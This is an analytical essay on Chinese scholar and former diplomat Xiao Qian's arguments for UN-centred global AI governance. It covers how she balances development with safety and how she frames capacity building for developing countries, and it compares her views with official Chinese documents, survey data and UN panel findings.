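# Xiao Qian on global AI governance and the role of the United Nations

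## Who Xiao Qian is and which institutions she writes about

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a former Chinese diplomat who works on the international politics of artificial intelligence at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She argues that all countries should help write the rules for AI, with the United Nations at the core of that effort. She also wants governments to advance development and safety together. In *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Xiao (2024) called the two the wings of a single body.

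Xiao writes about global AI governance, which covers the standards, declarations, agreements and meetings through which states and companies try to manage a technology that crosses borders, though very little of it is law. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (April 2025), Xiao noted that countries were passing AI laws at home but that no binding global treaty on AI existed. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI has since counted more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary. Because there are many forums and they have few powers, governments disagree about which ones should matter most. Xiao favors the UN.

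### From the foreign ministry to Tsinghua

Xiao served from 2003 to 2014 in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and its embassies in Russia and Britain, rising from third secretary to first secretary. According to CISS's *XIAO Qian*, a profile on the website of one of her two institutes, she joined the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in 2015, and her work there included tasks for the Congress's spokesperson. The other institute's profile, I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, describes her as working from the same year with a new strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, for which she organised meetings of Chinese and American experts.

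Xiao moved to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped found the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where she is now deputy director, and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), where she is vice dean. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts that run alongside official diplomacy, or replace it when governments are not speaking.

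I-AIIG takes part in the UN process that Xiao recommends. Its dean, Xue Lan, spoke at a UN consultation in March 2026 and called the UN-led discussions "both timely and important" (I-AIIG, *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance*, 2026). In July 2026 I-AIIG co-hosted an official side event in Geneva. Xue does not speak for Xiao, although both want risk control and development on one agenda. But her institute gains standing when the UN process gains influence.

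Xiao's proposals reflect her years as a diplomat. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article that the American magazine Foreign Policy first ran in English in August 2026, Xiao (2026) recommended emergency contact points between agencies, a joint technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. These are tools of arms control and crisis management, and she leaves the engineering of safe systems to others.

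### What she publishes, and what it can show

Most of Xiao's public writing on AI governance is short commentaries. Global Times belongs to the group that publishes People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. CGTN, where she is a "special commentator", is the international arm of China's state broadcaster. A Hong Kong foundation runs the website China-US Focus to promote exchange between the two countries. The site's author page, *Xiao Qian*, lists eight pieces between February 2024 and May 2026, most of them about China's relations with the United States or Europe's place between the two. Xiao regularly argues for governance under the UN, but often briefly, at the end of an article about something else. In the April 2025 piece on trust, for example, her own call for it comes in the second-to-last paragraph.

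Texts of this kind are good evidence of what she is willing to argue in public and when, but poor evidence of how her proposals would work. In the April 2025 commentary, for example, she asks China and the United States to explore "an authoritative organization to regulate behavior and protect actors", but names no members, voting rule or penalty for a state that ignores it. Commentaries also cannot show what she tells officials in private, or whether officials listen.

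Xiao's conference remarks and podcasts need more careful attribution. The public source for her 2026 Shanghai Forum talk is the organisers' summary, *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026), which presents her ideas but may not use her wording. On podcasts she usually asks the questions. In CISS's *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* (2026), she interviewed a colleague about whether the power to make rules had spread beyond a few states. She was host and executive producer of CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), whose guests were a Fudan University scholar and a former Meta executive. The guests' answers are their own, and the programme notes, which describe Chinese initiatives warmly, are unsigned.

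Xiao also moves between reporting China's position and stating her own within her articles. In the April 2025 commentary, she describes the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, and attributes the wish for the UN to lead to "the Chinese side". A few paragraphs later, she urges both countries, in her own voice, to work under the UN framework. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, published in July 2026, Xiao (2026) mostly explained Chinese initiatives, with approval, to CGTN's foreign audience and used the first person only for her impressions of meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. Below, only statements she makes for herself count as her position.

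Her career, her outlets and some of her language place her close to official policy. In *中国创新向世界展现新图景*, a Global Times round table (Xiao, Davies and Huo, 2025), she praised the Global AI Governance Action Plan, the list of practical steps for cooperation that China published in July 2025, and accused a rival American plan of clinging to technological hegemony. Two months later Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, used similar language at a UN meeting, where he said countries should oppose the use of AI to maintain hegemony and support the UN as the "main channel" of governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

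That does not make her a spokesperson. Neither institute's profile lists a current government post, and CGTN printed an editor's note that the opinions in her article were her own. She has also written things that a ministry would hesitate to publish. In the 2024 Global Times article, she described China as still a follower in core AI capabilities, behind the United States in top talent, start-ups, basic algorithms, training data and computing power. In Foreign Policy, she faulted Beijing for setting out no clear public agenda for the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to in May 2026, which left Washington to shape the discussion. Both criticisms concern China's position or preparation, not the direction of its policy. She seems to be a scholar who shares the official framework, explains it abroad and presses for it to work better.

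### Multilateral and plurilateral forums

Much of Xiao's argument depends on who takes part in AI governance forums. A multilateral forum here means one open to all states. The UN General Assembly is the standard example, because each of the 193 member states has a seat and one vote, whatever its size or its share of the world's computing power.

A plurilateral forum brings together a limited number of states through invitation, alliance or shared interest. One example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* how the leaders at its June 2026 summit in Évian discussed AI over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but partners attend at the host's invitation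 and have no right to return.

Seven governments can agree on a text faster than 193 can, and a small group can choose the states where the leading companies are based. But a country outside that group has no say over standards that may later reach it through trade or the AI products it imports.

### The institutions in order of date

- 18 October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced at the Belt and Road Forum, by the account in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), is one government's text, with no member states and no binding force.
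- November 2023 to February 2026: the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain, went on to Seoul and Paris and reached New Delhi with the India AI Impact Summit that Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions, bring together the governments and companies that each host invites, and their declarations bind nobody.
- 21 March 2024: General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States sponsored, deals with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and is a recommendation to all 193 UN members.
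- 1 July 2024: General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China sponsored, deals with help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure and is likewise a recommendation to all members.
- 26 August 2025: the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created on this date, consists of 40 experts who assess research and may not prescribe policy.
- 6–7 July 2026: the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva, is open to every government as well as to companies, researchers and civil society, and has the power to discuss but not to decide.
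- 16 July 2026: the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), for which 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, is an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in that city, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and China gives its purpose as promoting cooperation and governance.

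WAICO's membership is still changing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. Two months before the founding, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, still found WAICO's functions and operations unclear.

### What the UN Panel and the Dialogue may do

The Panel and the Dialogue come closest to the arrangement Xiao wants. The UN General Assembly established both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which carried out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024. The preamble limits both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed such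 human control when they met in Lima in November 2024.

The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people for the Panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

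The Panel synthesises existing research into one summary report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue. Under the resolution, the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered seven fields, from AI science to child safety and governance. In announcing it, the Panel said that governments need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That choice may help the report find readers in rival capitals, but it also leaves the decision about what to do entirely to governments.

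The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it came to appointing the Panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel as an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. A majority that large can set up a UN body over American objections, but it cannot oblige the United States to use the body's work.

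The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects under the resolution include safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Two co-chairs, again one from a developing and one from a developed country, write their own summary of each session, so no government has to accept its contents. The Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues count all 193 member states as participants. All 193 had the right to attend, but CADE's figure is the better guide to how many did.

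The second session, in New York in May 2027, comes closer to negotiation. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Funding is another weak point, because the UN Secretariat must support both bodies from existing resources and any additional support depends on voluntary contributions.

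Chatham House judged that the approach that came out of Geneva, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" linking existing initiatives, cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. It expected the most useful results among other countries, in work such as agreeing on shared terminology and making reports of AI incidents compatible. A new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone, because it is based on an Assembly resolution, but could let it become a lower priority.

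## Her argument for governing development and safety together under the UN

Xiao made her case most fully in the Global Times article of July 2024, written just after the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building. Xiao does not number her steps, but her reasoning runs through four premises to a conclusion:

1. Most countries, above all developing ones, have not yet been able to use AI and benefit from it.
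2. States have only a basic understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and they perceive those risks differently. They are therefore far from agreeing on what "AI safety" covers or how to govern it.
3. Safety is therefore not the whole of AI governance, and it does not belong to a club of developed countries.
4. Some risks are more than any single state can handle.

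Her conclusion is that governance should unite more countries within the UN framework and advance development and safety in balance.

The first premise comes from Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, whom she cites on the resolution, and few people dispute it. Her argument depends mostly on the third. If most countries have gained little from AI, an agenda about danger alone leaves out what they need, and if states do not agree on what safety means, a few of them should not define it for the rest. By mid-2024 Britain and South Korea had hosted AI safety summits, and several rich countries had founded AI safety institutes. But China had signed the declaration at the first summit, so the group was less closed than her phrase suggests.

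The fourth premise supports cooperation but does not show that it should happen under the UN, since the few states that host frontier AI companies could cooperate among themselves. In her last paragraph, Xiao also calls for market rules to guide the worldwide allocation of computing power, data and algorithms, and for talent, capital and technology to move freely. None of her premises supports these demands, which would rule out American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

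### Do countries disagree about the risks?

Xiao supported the second premise with a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78% agreed, as did 76% in Saudi Arabia and 71% in India. People in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Canada were less positive.

That question does not measure views of catastrophic risk. Someone can expect a translation app to do more good than harm and still fear that a far more capable system could help terrorists build a weapon or escape human control. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. In the version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) ranks third among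 the students' concerns, after surveillance and misinformation. The ranking does not show how strong the concern was, but these mostly optimistic students did not dismiss it.

Comparisons between countries give a stronger reason to doubt that general enthusiasm for AI is a good guide to perceived risk. In an international survey covered in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Italians and Americans, the highest share in the survey. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports how members of Generation Z rated AI's dangers. In India and the United States, 40% called them "very serious", the highest share, compared with 13% in Italy. The two surveys are not strictly comparable because GlobeScan's figures cover only young people, but Indians were less likely than Italians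 to be mainly concerned about AI in the first survey and more likely to call its dangers very serious in the second.

GlobeScan's results do not divide rich countries from poor ones either. Indonesia and South Africa (both 39%) were close to the United States, and Japan (12%) was close to China (13%).

Xiao's figures were also out of date when she used them. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), opinion moved suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared, and has not shifted much since. But the regional pattern has lasted. In 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Across the 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, often in the same people.

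The AI Index, a yearly report from a Stanford University institute, shows the same mixture. In 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said AI products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, so at least 11% held both views. The gap between some countries has also narrowed slightly. From 2022 to 2025, the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 9 in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

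Polls like these support Xiao's third premise better than her second. Governments in much of Asia and Latin America answer to people who expect to gain from AI, and would have trouble persuading them to accept an agreement that only restricts it. In the survey that Axios covered, 48% of people had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, which is a reason not to let one country write the rules.

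Her April 2025 article on trust contains better evidence that governments disagree. Xiao wrote that at the Geneva talks of May 2024, the Chinese side emphasised AI development and objected to American trade restrictions, while the American side concentrated on safety risks and alleged Chinese misuse of AI. Shortly before those talks, Ma Xinmin, the Chinese foreign ministry's legal adviser, listed four contests in AI governance in a speech that appears in Geopolitechs' *"Four battles" between the West and the East on global AI governance*. They concern who leads, which approach to regulation prevails, whether data stays under national control, and how to balance development, national security and human rights. These are disputes about power and values rather than about how dangerous advanced AI is, so better science would not settle them.

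Governments were closer to agreement on the dangers of AI than Xiao assumed. The Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States signed in November 2023, described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, quotes that line alongside a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they do not give a balanced picture of Chinese policy, but they are evidence that Chinese leaders discuss loss of control in public. Xiao has since written that China and the United States are starting to converge on the importance of AI safety.

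The other half of the premise, that states understand frontier AI poorly, is easier to accept. Xiao treats it as a reason for rules that governments can revise. According to CISS's *Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao Attend the AI for Good Global Summit* (2024), she warned at a UN technology meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that geopolitical tension could divide AI development, and called for a flexible, inclusive policy framework, updated promptly as the technology changes. The short summary of her remarks does not cover who would make the updates or what would trigger them.

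### Is failing to develop the greatest insecurity?

Towards the end of the 2024 article, Xiao summed up her case by writing that, with a technology that develops so fast and has so many uses, not cooperating is the greatest risk and not developing is the greatest insecurity.

Some of the maxim's force comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which, as Huang points out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, means both safety and security. An AI system has *anquan* if it does not cause accidents or escape control, while a country has it if it is not dependent on others or exposed to attack. A country without AI skills may well lack security in that sense, but that does not mean faster development makes AI systems safer.

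"Development" is just as broad. It can mean bringing existing tools to clinics, schools and farms, or building more capable models. The maxim is plausible for the spread of existing tools, because a country that cannot use AI will also struggle to test the foreign systems it buys. Most of the countries Xiao has in mind are far from building frontier AI. But the maxim is bad advice for the companies that do build it, mainly in the United States and China, because they can raise the risk for everyone by going faster.

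Some people in China also argue for putting safety first, including Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who did so in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). According to MIRI, he said at a panel in April 2026 that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. If he is right, moving too fast is a worse mistake than moving too slowly, because a country can catch up after a slow start but nobody can reverse the loss of human control. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have been diagnosed earlier, and many of them live in poor countries. This harm is a strong reason to spread today's tools quickly, but a much weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

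The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that a country gets steady development by controlling safety risks. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, came closer to this than Xiao did. In March 2024 he called for equal emphasis on development and security, but added that one should check the brakes before setting off, according to *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

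Xiao's image of two wings also gives governments no rule for when development and safety conflict. She wants more open-source AI, which people can adapt and run for themselves. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take them back from people who want to misuse the model. A government that accepts the need for balance must still decide whether to allow the release. By May 2026 Xiao was placing somewhat more emphasis on caution, and she criticised talk of an AI race for putting speed ahead of safety.

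### The 2023 Initiative and her account of it

Xiao treats the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as the basis of China's approach. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General five days after Xi Jinping announced it, under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the ban on biological weapons (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

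In the 2024 article, Xiao quoted only the passage on developing countries from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In July 2026 she called the whole document the "normative foundation" of China's vision. By her account, it recognises that governance should be a platform for "delivering global public goods" and not become an instrument of "technological containment". The table compares her treatment with the official English text.

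| Subject | China's position in the text | Xiao's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | More representation and voice; equal rights, opportunities and rules; assistance | Quotes it in 2024 |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" | Stresses it in 2026 as opposition to containment |
| The UN | Supports discussions within the UN framework on an institution to govern AI | Argues for the UN in 2024; leaves it out of her 2026 summary of the Initiative |
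| Sovereignty | Suppliers must respect other countries' sovereignty and laws; no use of AI to interfere in their "social systems and social order" | Mentions only respect for different development paths |
| Risk testing | Testing and assessment by level of risk, with stricter or looser management to match | Leaves it out |
| Human control | AI must always remain under human control and be open to review, monitoring and tracing | Leaves it out |

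The Initiative's commitment to the UN is weaker than Xiao's. It comes in the last sentence, where China supports "discussions" about an institution but doesn't propose one. Chinese officials later strengthened this position. Wang Yi said in March 2024 that countries should set up such an institution under the UN, and in the July 2025 Action Plan China called the UN the "main channel". Xiao's argument for UN-centred governance is therefore closer to later Chinese policy than to the Initiative, which she calls the foundation.

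The phrase "public goods" is not in the Initiative either, but it is close to the wording of the Action Plan, in which China describes AI as "an international public good". Economists use the term for something that many people can use without using it up or shutting others out. A published method for testing AI systems fits that description. Advanced chips do not, because a chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to everyone else. Even if AI is called a public good, it remains undecided who pays for scarce resources such as chips.

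It is odd that Xiao doesn't mention the Initiative's passages on risk testing and human control, because they are the best evidence that China's approach covers both development and safety. Huang found that the Initiative is full of language Western readers would recognise as AI safety, and that its testing proposal is consistent with those of the United States, Britain and the EU. Quoting it would have helped Xiao show the two goals together in one text, but it would also have undercut her claim that countries are far from agreeing on what safety means. She may simply have left the passages out because the 2024 article was about a resolution on capacity building and the 2026 one was a short preview of a conference in Shanghai.

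### From principles to practice

In the July 2026 article, Xiao presents three Chinese documents as a sequence. The 2023 Initiative sets out the principles. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 turns them into cooperation on skills, technical exchanges, standards, talent and dialogue. The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative of September 2025 then puts development "at the center of AI governance", with uses in fields such as healthcare, education and farming.

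The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is broader than her summary. The tenth of its 13 points deals entirely with safety, including timely risk assessment, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace the use of AI services. Another point supports the early operation of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

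The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has far less on risk. It proposes five "campaigns", for public well-being, technological advancement, industry, culture and talent. Its only reference to security in general is a wish that development and "greater security reinforce each other". Xiao describes this sequence of documents as a move from principle to practice, but the documents also move away from safety. Risk and human control appear throughout the 2023 text, are the subject of one of the 13 points in the Action Plan, and are almost absent from the AI+ document.

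Xiao justifies this by arguing that, for many countries in the Global South, development uses of AI are often more immediate than debates over frontier models. That may well be true, and a document about development need not repeat everything in the other two. The Chinese government has not dropped the subject of safety, since Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems in his 2026 speech. But if development and safety are to advance in balance, safety needs practical programmes of its own, and her account of China's progress does not include any.

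She also writes that governance succeeds when countries build institutions that can carry out their declarations. The two 2025 documents are still closer to declarations than to such institutions. China invites other countries to take part, but the texts contain no deadlines, budgets or reporting duties. The programmes that provide money and training to support them are part of her argument for capacity building.

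### Whose interests does the Initiative serve?

Critics think the Initiative reflects China's own needs. Huang notes that Xi announced it two weeks before the first AI safety summit, when American controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips. A demand for equal access to AI could win support from developing countries and put pressure on those controls. After Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026, The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) called China's efforts to shape AI norms "largely self-serving". It quoted Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, as saying that China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent because it needs them at this stage.

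Other critics object to the political content. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China's framework prioritizes sovereignty and state control, with limited attention to nongovernmental actors. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China wants to spread its domestic norms, and that a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it.

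The Initiative's text only partly supports them. In it, China invites civil organisations to take part, opposes discrimination and promises to protect privacy. The sovereignty clause would also bind Chinese companies that sell AI abroad. But the Initiative's opposition to interference in "social order" would give a government that censors its citizens a reason to object to a foreign chatbot that answers their questions freely.

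Xiao (2026) gives her best reply in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, an article first published in the South China Morning Post in April 2026. She concedes that China "has an interest" in an open international environment for AI, but argues that developing countries share that interest. Building their own technological ecosystems would take too much money and time, so most of them can get advanced AI only by joining ecosystems that a handful of firms often dominate, on terms those firms have set. If governments use security standards and controls mainly to raise barriers, these countries lose the few options they have.

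Her example is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to approximate the performance of a larger one at lower cost. American companies have used similar methods among themselves, she writes, but some American policymakers and firms now treat distilled models as a threat to national security.

This responds well to the charge of self-interest, since a proposal can serve China and still be right for Kenya or Laos, but it does not address the objection about rights, which the article never mentions. The argument about dependence also applies to Chinese suppliers. Basu points out that companies such as Huawei hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage there.

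Her reply also depends on distinguishing real security measures from excuses for exclusion. Xiao accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns, and in April 2025 she suggested that China and the United States each define the sensitive areas in which they will not cooperate, then avoid continually expanding them. That would make new restrictions easier to notice and challenge. But each government would still define its own sensitive areas, and she does not propose anyone to judge whether those definitions are reasonable.

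## What she means by capacity building for developing countries

In the language of development aid, capacity building means helping a country gain what it needs to do something for itself. For AI, that includes skills, computing power, data and institutions. Xiao uses the term without defining it, and since 2024 she has asked for three things that fall under it:

- Access to technology: besides open-source AI and the free movement of talent, capital and technology, Xiao called in 2024 for non-discriminatory access to markets. She also named computing power among the shortages that hold developing countries back.
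- Skills: in March 2025 she told a UN conference in Geneva that universities can train people from developing countries.
- A voice in making rules: in 2024 she quoted the 2023 Initiative's passage on representation, and noted that a China–Africa statement and a Chinese–French declaration had made the same demand that spring.

Different people control each of these three. A university can run a course with its own staff, but companies decide whether to publish a model, and governments decide which chips may leave the country. A state can gain one without the others, for example by winning a seat in a negotiation when it has nobody who can read the technical draft. Xiao does not rank the three, but *The Differentiated Global South*, by Cai and Guan of Fudan University (2026), concludes that inclusive governance rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision".

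Her institute has since proposed a stricter definition of capacity. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, where Xiao moderated the opening session, Xue Lan presented a draft World AI Capacity Index covering 92 countries. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the index defines capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value, and it assesses regulation together with development. Xiao's articles give no way to judge whether a training programme has changed anything, and an index like this could help show that.

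She spoke on a panel about knowledge and capacity building at a UN Institute for Disarmament Research conference in Geneva. According to CISS's *XIAO Qian Attends Academic Exchange on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva* (2025), she thought universities could build communities of people who study AI governance, organise international exchanges and offer training programmes to developing countries. Her own university, Tsinghua, provides such training and hosted the second in a series of AI capacity-building workshops in May 2025, China Daily (2025) reported.

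### The General Assembly resolution of July 2024

Xiao wrote her 2024 article to welcome resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Xiao counted more than 140 co-sponsors, and China's foreign minister, Wang (2024), put the number at 143 in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*.

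The resolution covers all three of Xiao's themes. In it, the Assembly encourages developed countries, and developing countries that can, to provide more training, technical assistance, research cooperation and technology. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for safe AI systems, and for developing countries to take a meaningful part in international discussions.

Nothing in the General Assembly's resolution is binding. The Assembly only "encourages" and "calls upon" others to act, and the joint laboratories and training centres it proposes are voluntary. The resolution supports technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government can refuse to share. Any help from UN agencies must come from their existing resources, and the resolution does not cover military AI. These limits help explain the consensus, because a state could co-sponsor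 the resolution without promising any money.

Such broad support shows that few governments object to the aim, but it is weaker evidence for UN-centred governance. The Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but did not say where states should write the rules for AI. It also noted both the risks and the benefits of open-source models, while Xiao asked only for more openness.

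Xiao ended her April 2025 article on trust by urging the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to work together to improve AI capabilities in developing countries. She also listed capacity building among the less sensitive subjects on which the two could begin to talk. But she did not suggest a programme, budget or agency to run it.

### From access to the power to shape AI

In her July 2026 CGTN article, Xiao described the problem differently. Citing the UN's scientific panel, she wrote that the AI divide is "no longer simply about who has access to technology" and increasingly concerns who can shape AI's future.

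The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took a similar view in its preliminary report, which described the divide as "not just about access, but about capacity to influence" AI development. It split that capacity into infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The Panel cited the UN's trade and development agency, which counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

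Xiao describes a change over time, while the Panel offers a fuller way to measure the gap. She also treats the lack of capacity as a problem of developing countries, but the Panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Only her emphasis has changed, since she was already asking for a voice in rule-making in 2024. The new emphasis still raises the standard for aid, because a country can gain access by receiving a finished product but needs its own experts and equipment to change one.

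She left out the Panel's finding that AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, although it would have helped her argument. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry needs to be able to test a system in its patients' language to know whether it is safe. This evidence links capacity to safety much more directly than her image of two wings does.

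Xiao, not the Panel, then names three barriers: data localization requirements, which oblige companies to keep data inside a country; export controls on advanced chips; and restrictions on access to computing infrastructure. She does not name any government. The best-known chip controls are American, but China also restricts data flows. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data in the country, and some transfers abroad need a government security assessment.

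Data localization also fits poorly on a list of things that harm developing countries. The Panel says one advantage of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is that sensitive data can stay where it is. A government that keeps its health records in the country may gain more power to shape AI. Xiao objects only to "excessive" fragmentation, but she does not explain what counts as excessive. Chip controls directly limit China's purchases, but many poorer countries would struggle to pay for large data centres or supply them with electricity even without the controls.

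### What 5,000 training places can achieve

The clearest figure for Chinese capacity building comes from Xi Jinping rather than Xiao. On 17 July 2026 he promised developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, or 1,000 a year, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The offer is for developing countries in general. Divided among the 134 members of the G77, their negotiating group at the UN, it comes to about seven places each a year. If only WAICO's 29 founders shared the places, each would get about 34 a year, or about 28 if the seven countries that signed two weeks later were included.

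Thirty-four people a year could staff a new regulator in a country the size of Togo, but would make little difference in Pakistan. The length of the courses also matters, since a place at a short seminar may count as an opportunity. One course in Shanghai in April 2026 lasted two weeks and had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), the Fudan University centre that supported it. China would need about 48 courses of that size every year to fill 1,000 places. The Panel suggests joint doctoral programmes between leading and partner universities, which would be more lasting than short seminars and better suited to Xiao's emphasis on universities.

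Training can be useful even where computing power is scarce. Officials can learn to check a supplier's claims before they sign a contract, and engineers can adapt an existing model to a local language with far less computing power than its developer needed to train it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease. The programme prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat the patients it identified. When the Panel's report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI's benefits land "where institutions, skills and data already exist" (United Nations, 2026).

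Courses alone will not give a country the means to build advanced models, or even to run them. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. These counts don't account for size, but the Panel's figures on computing power are just as uneven. Free models do not remove the problem, because large ones still need a lot of memory to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. Even if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, several times as much as a single top AI chip provides.

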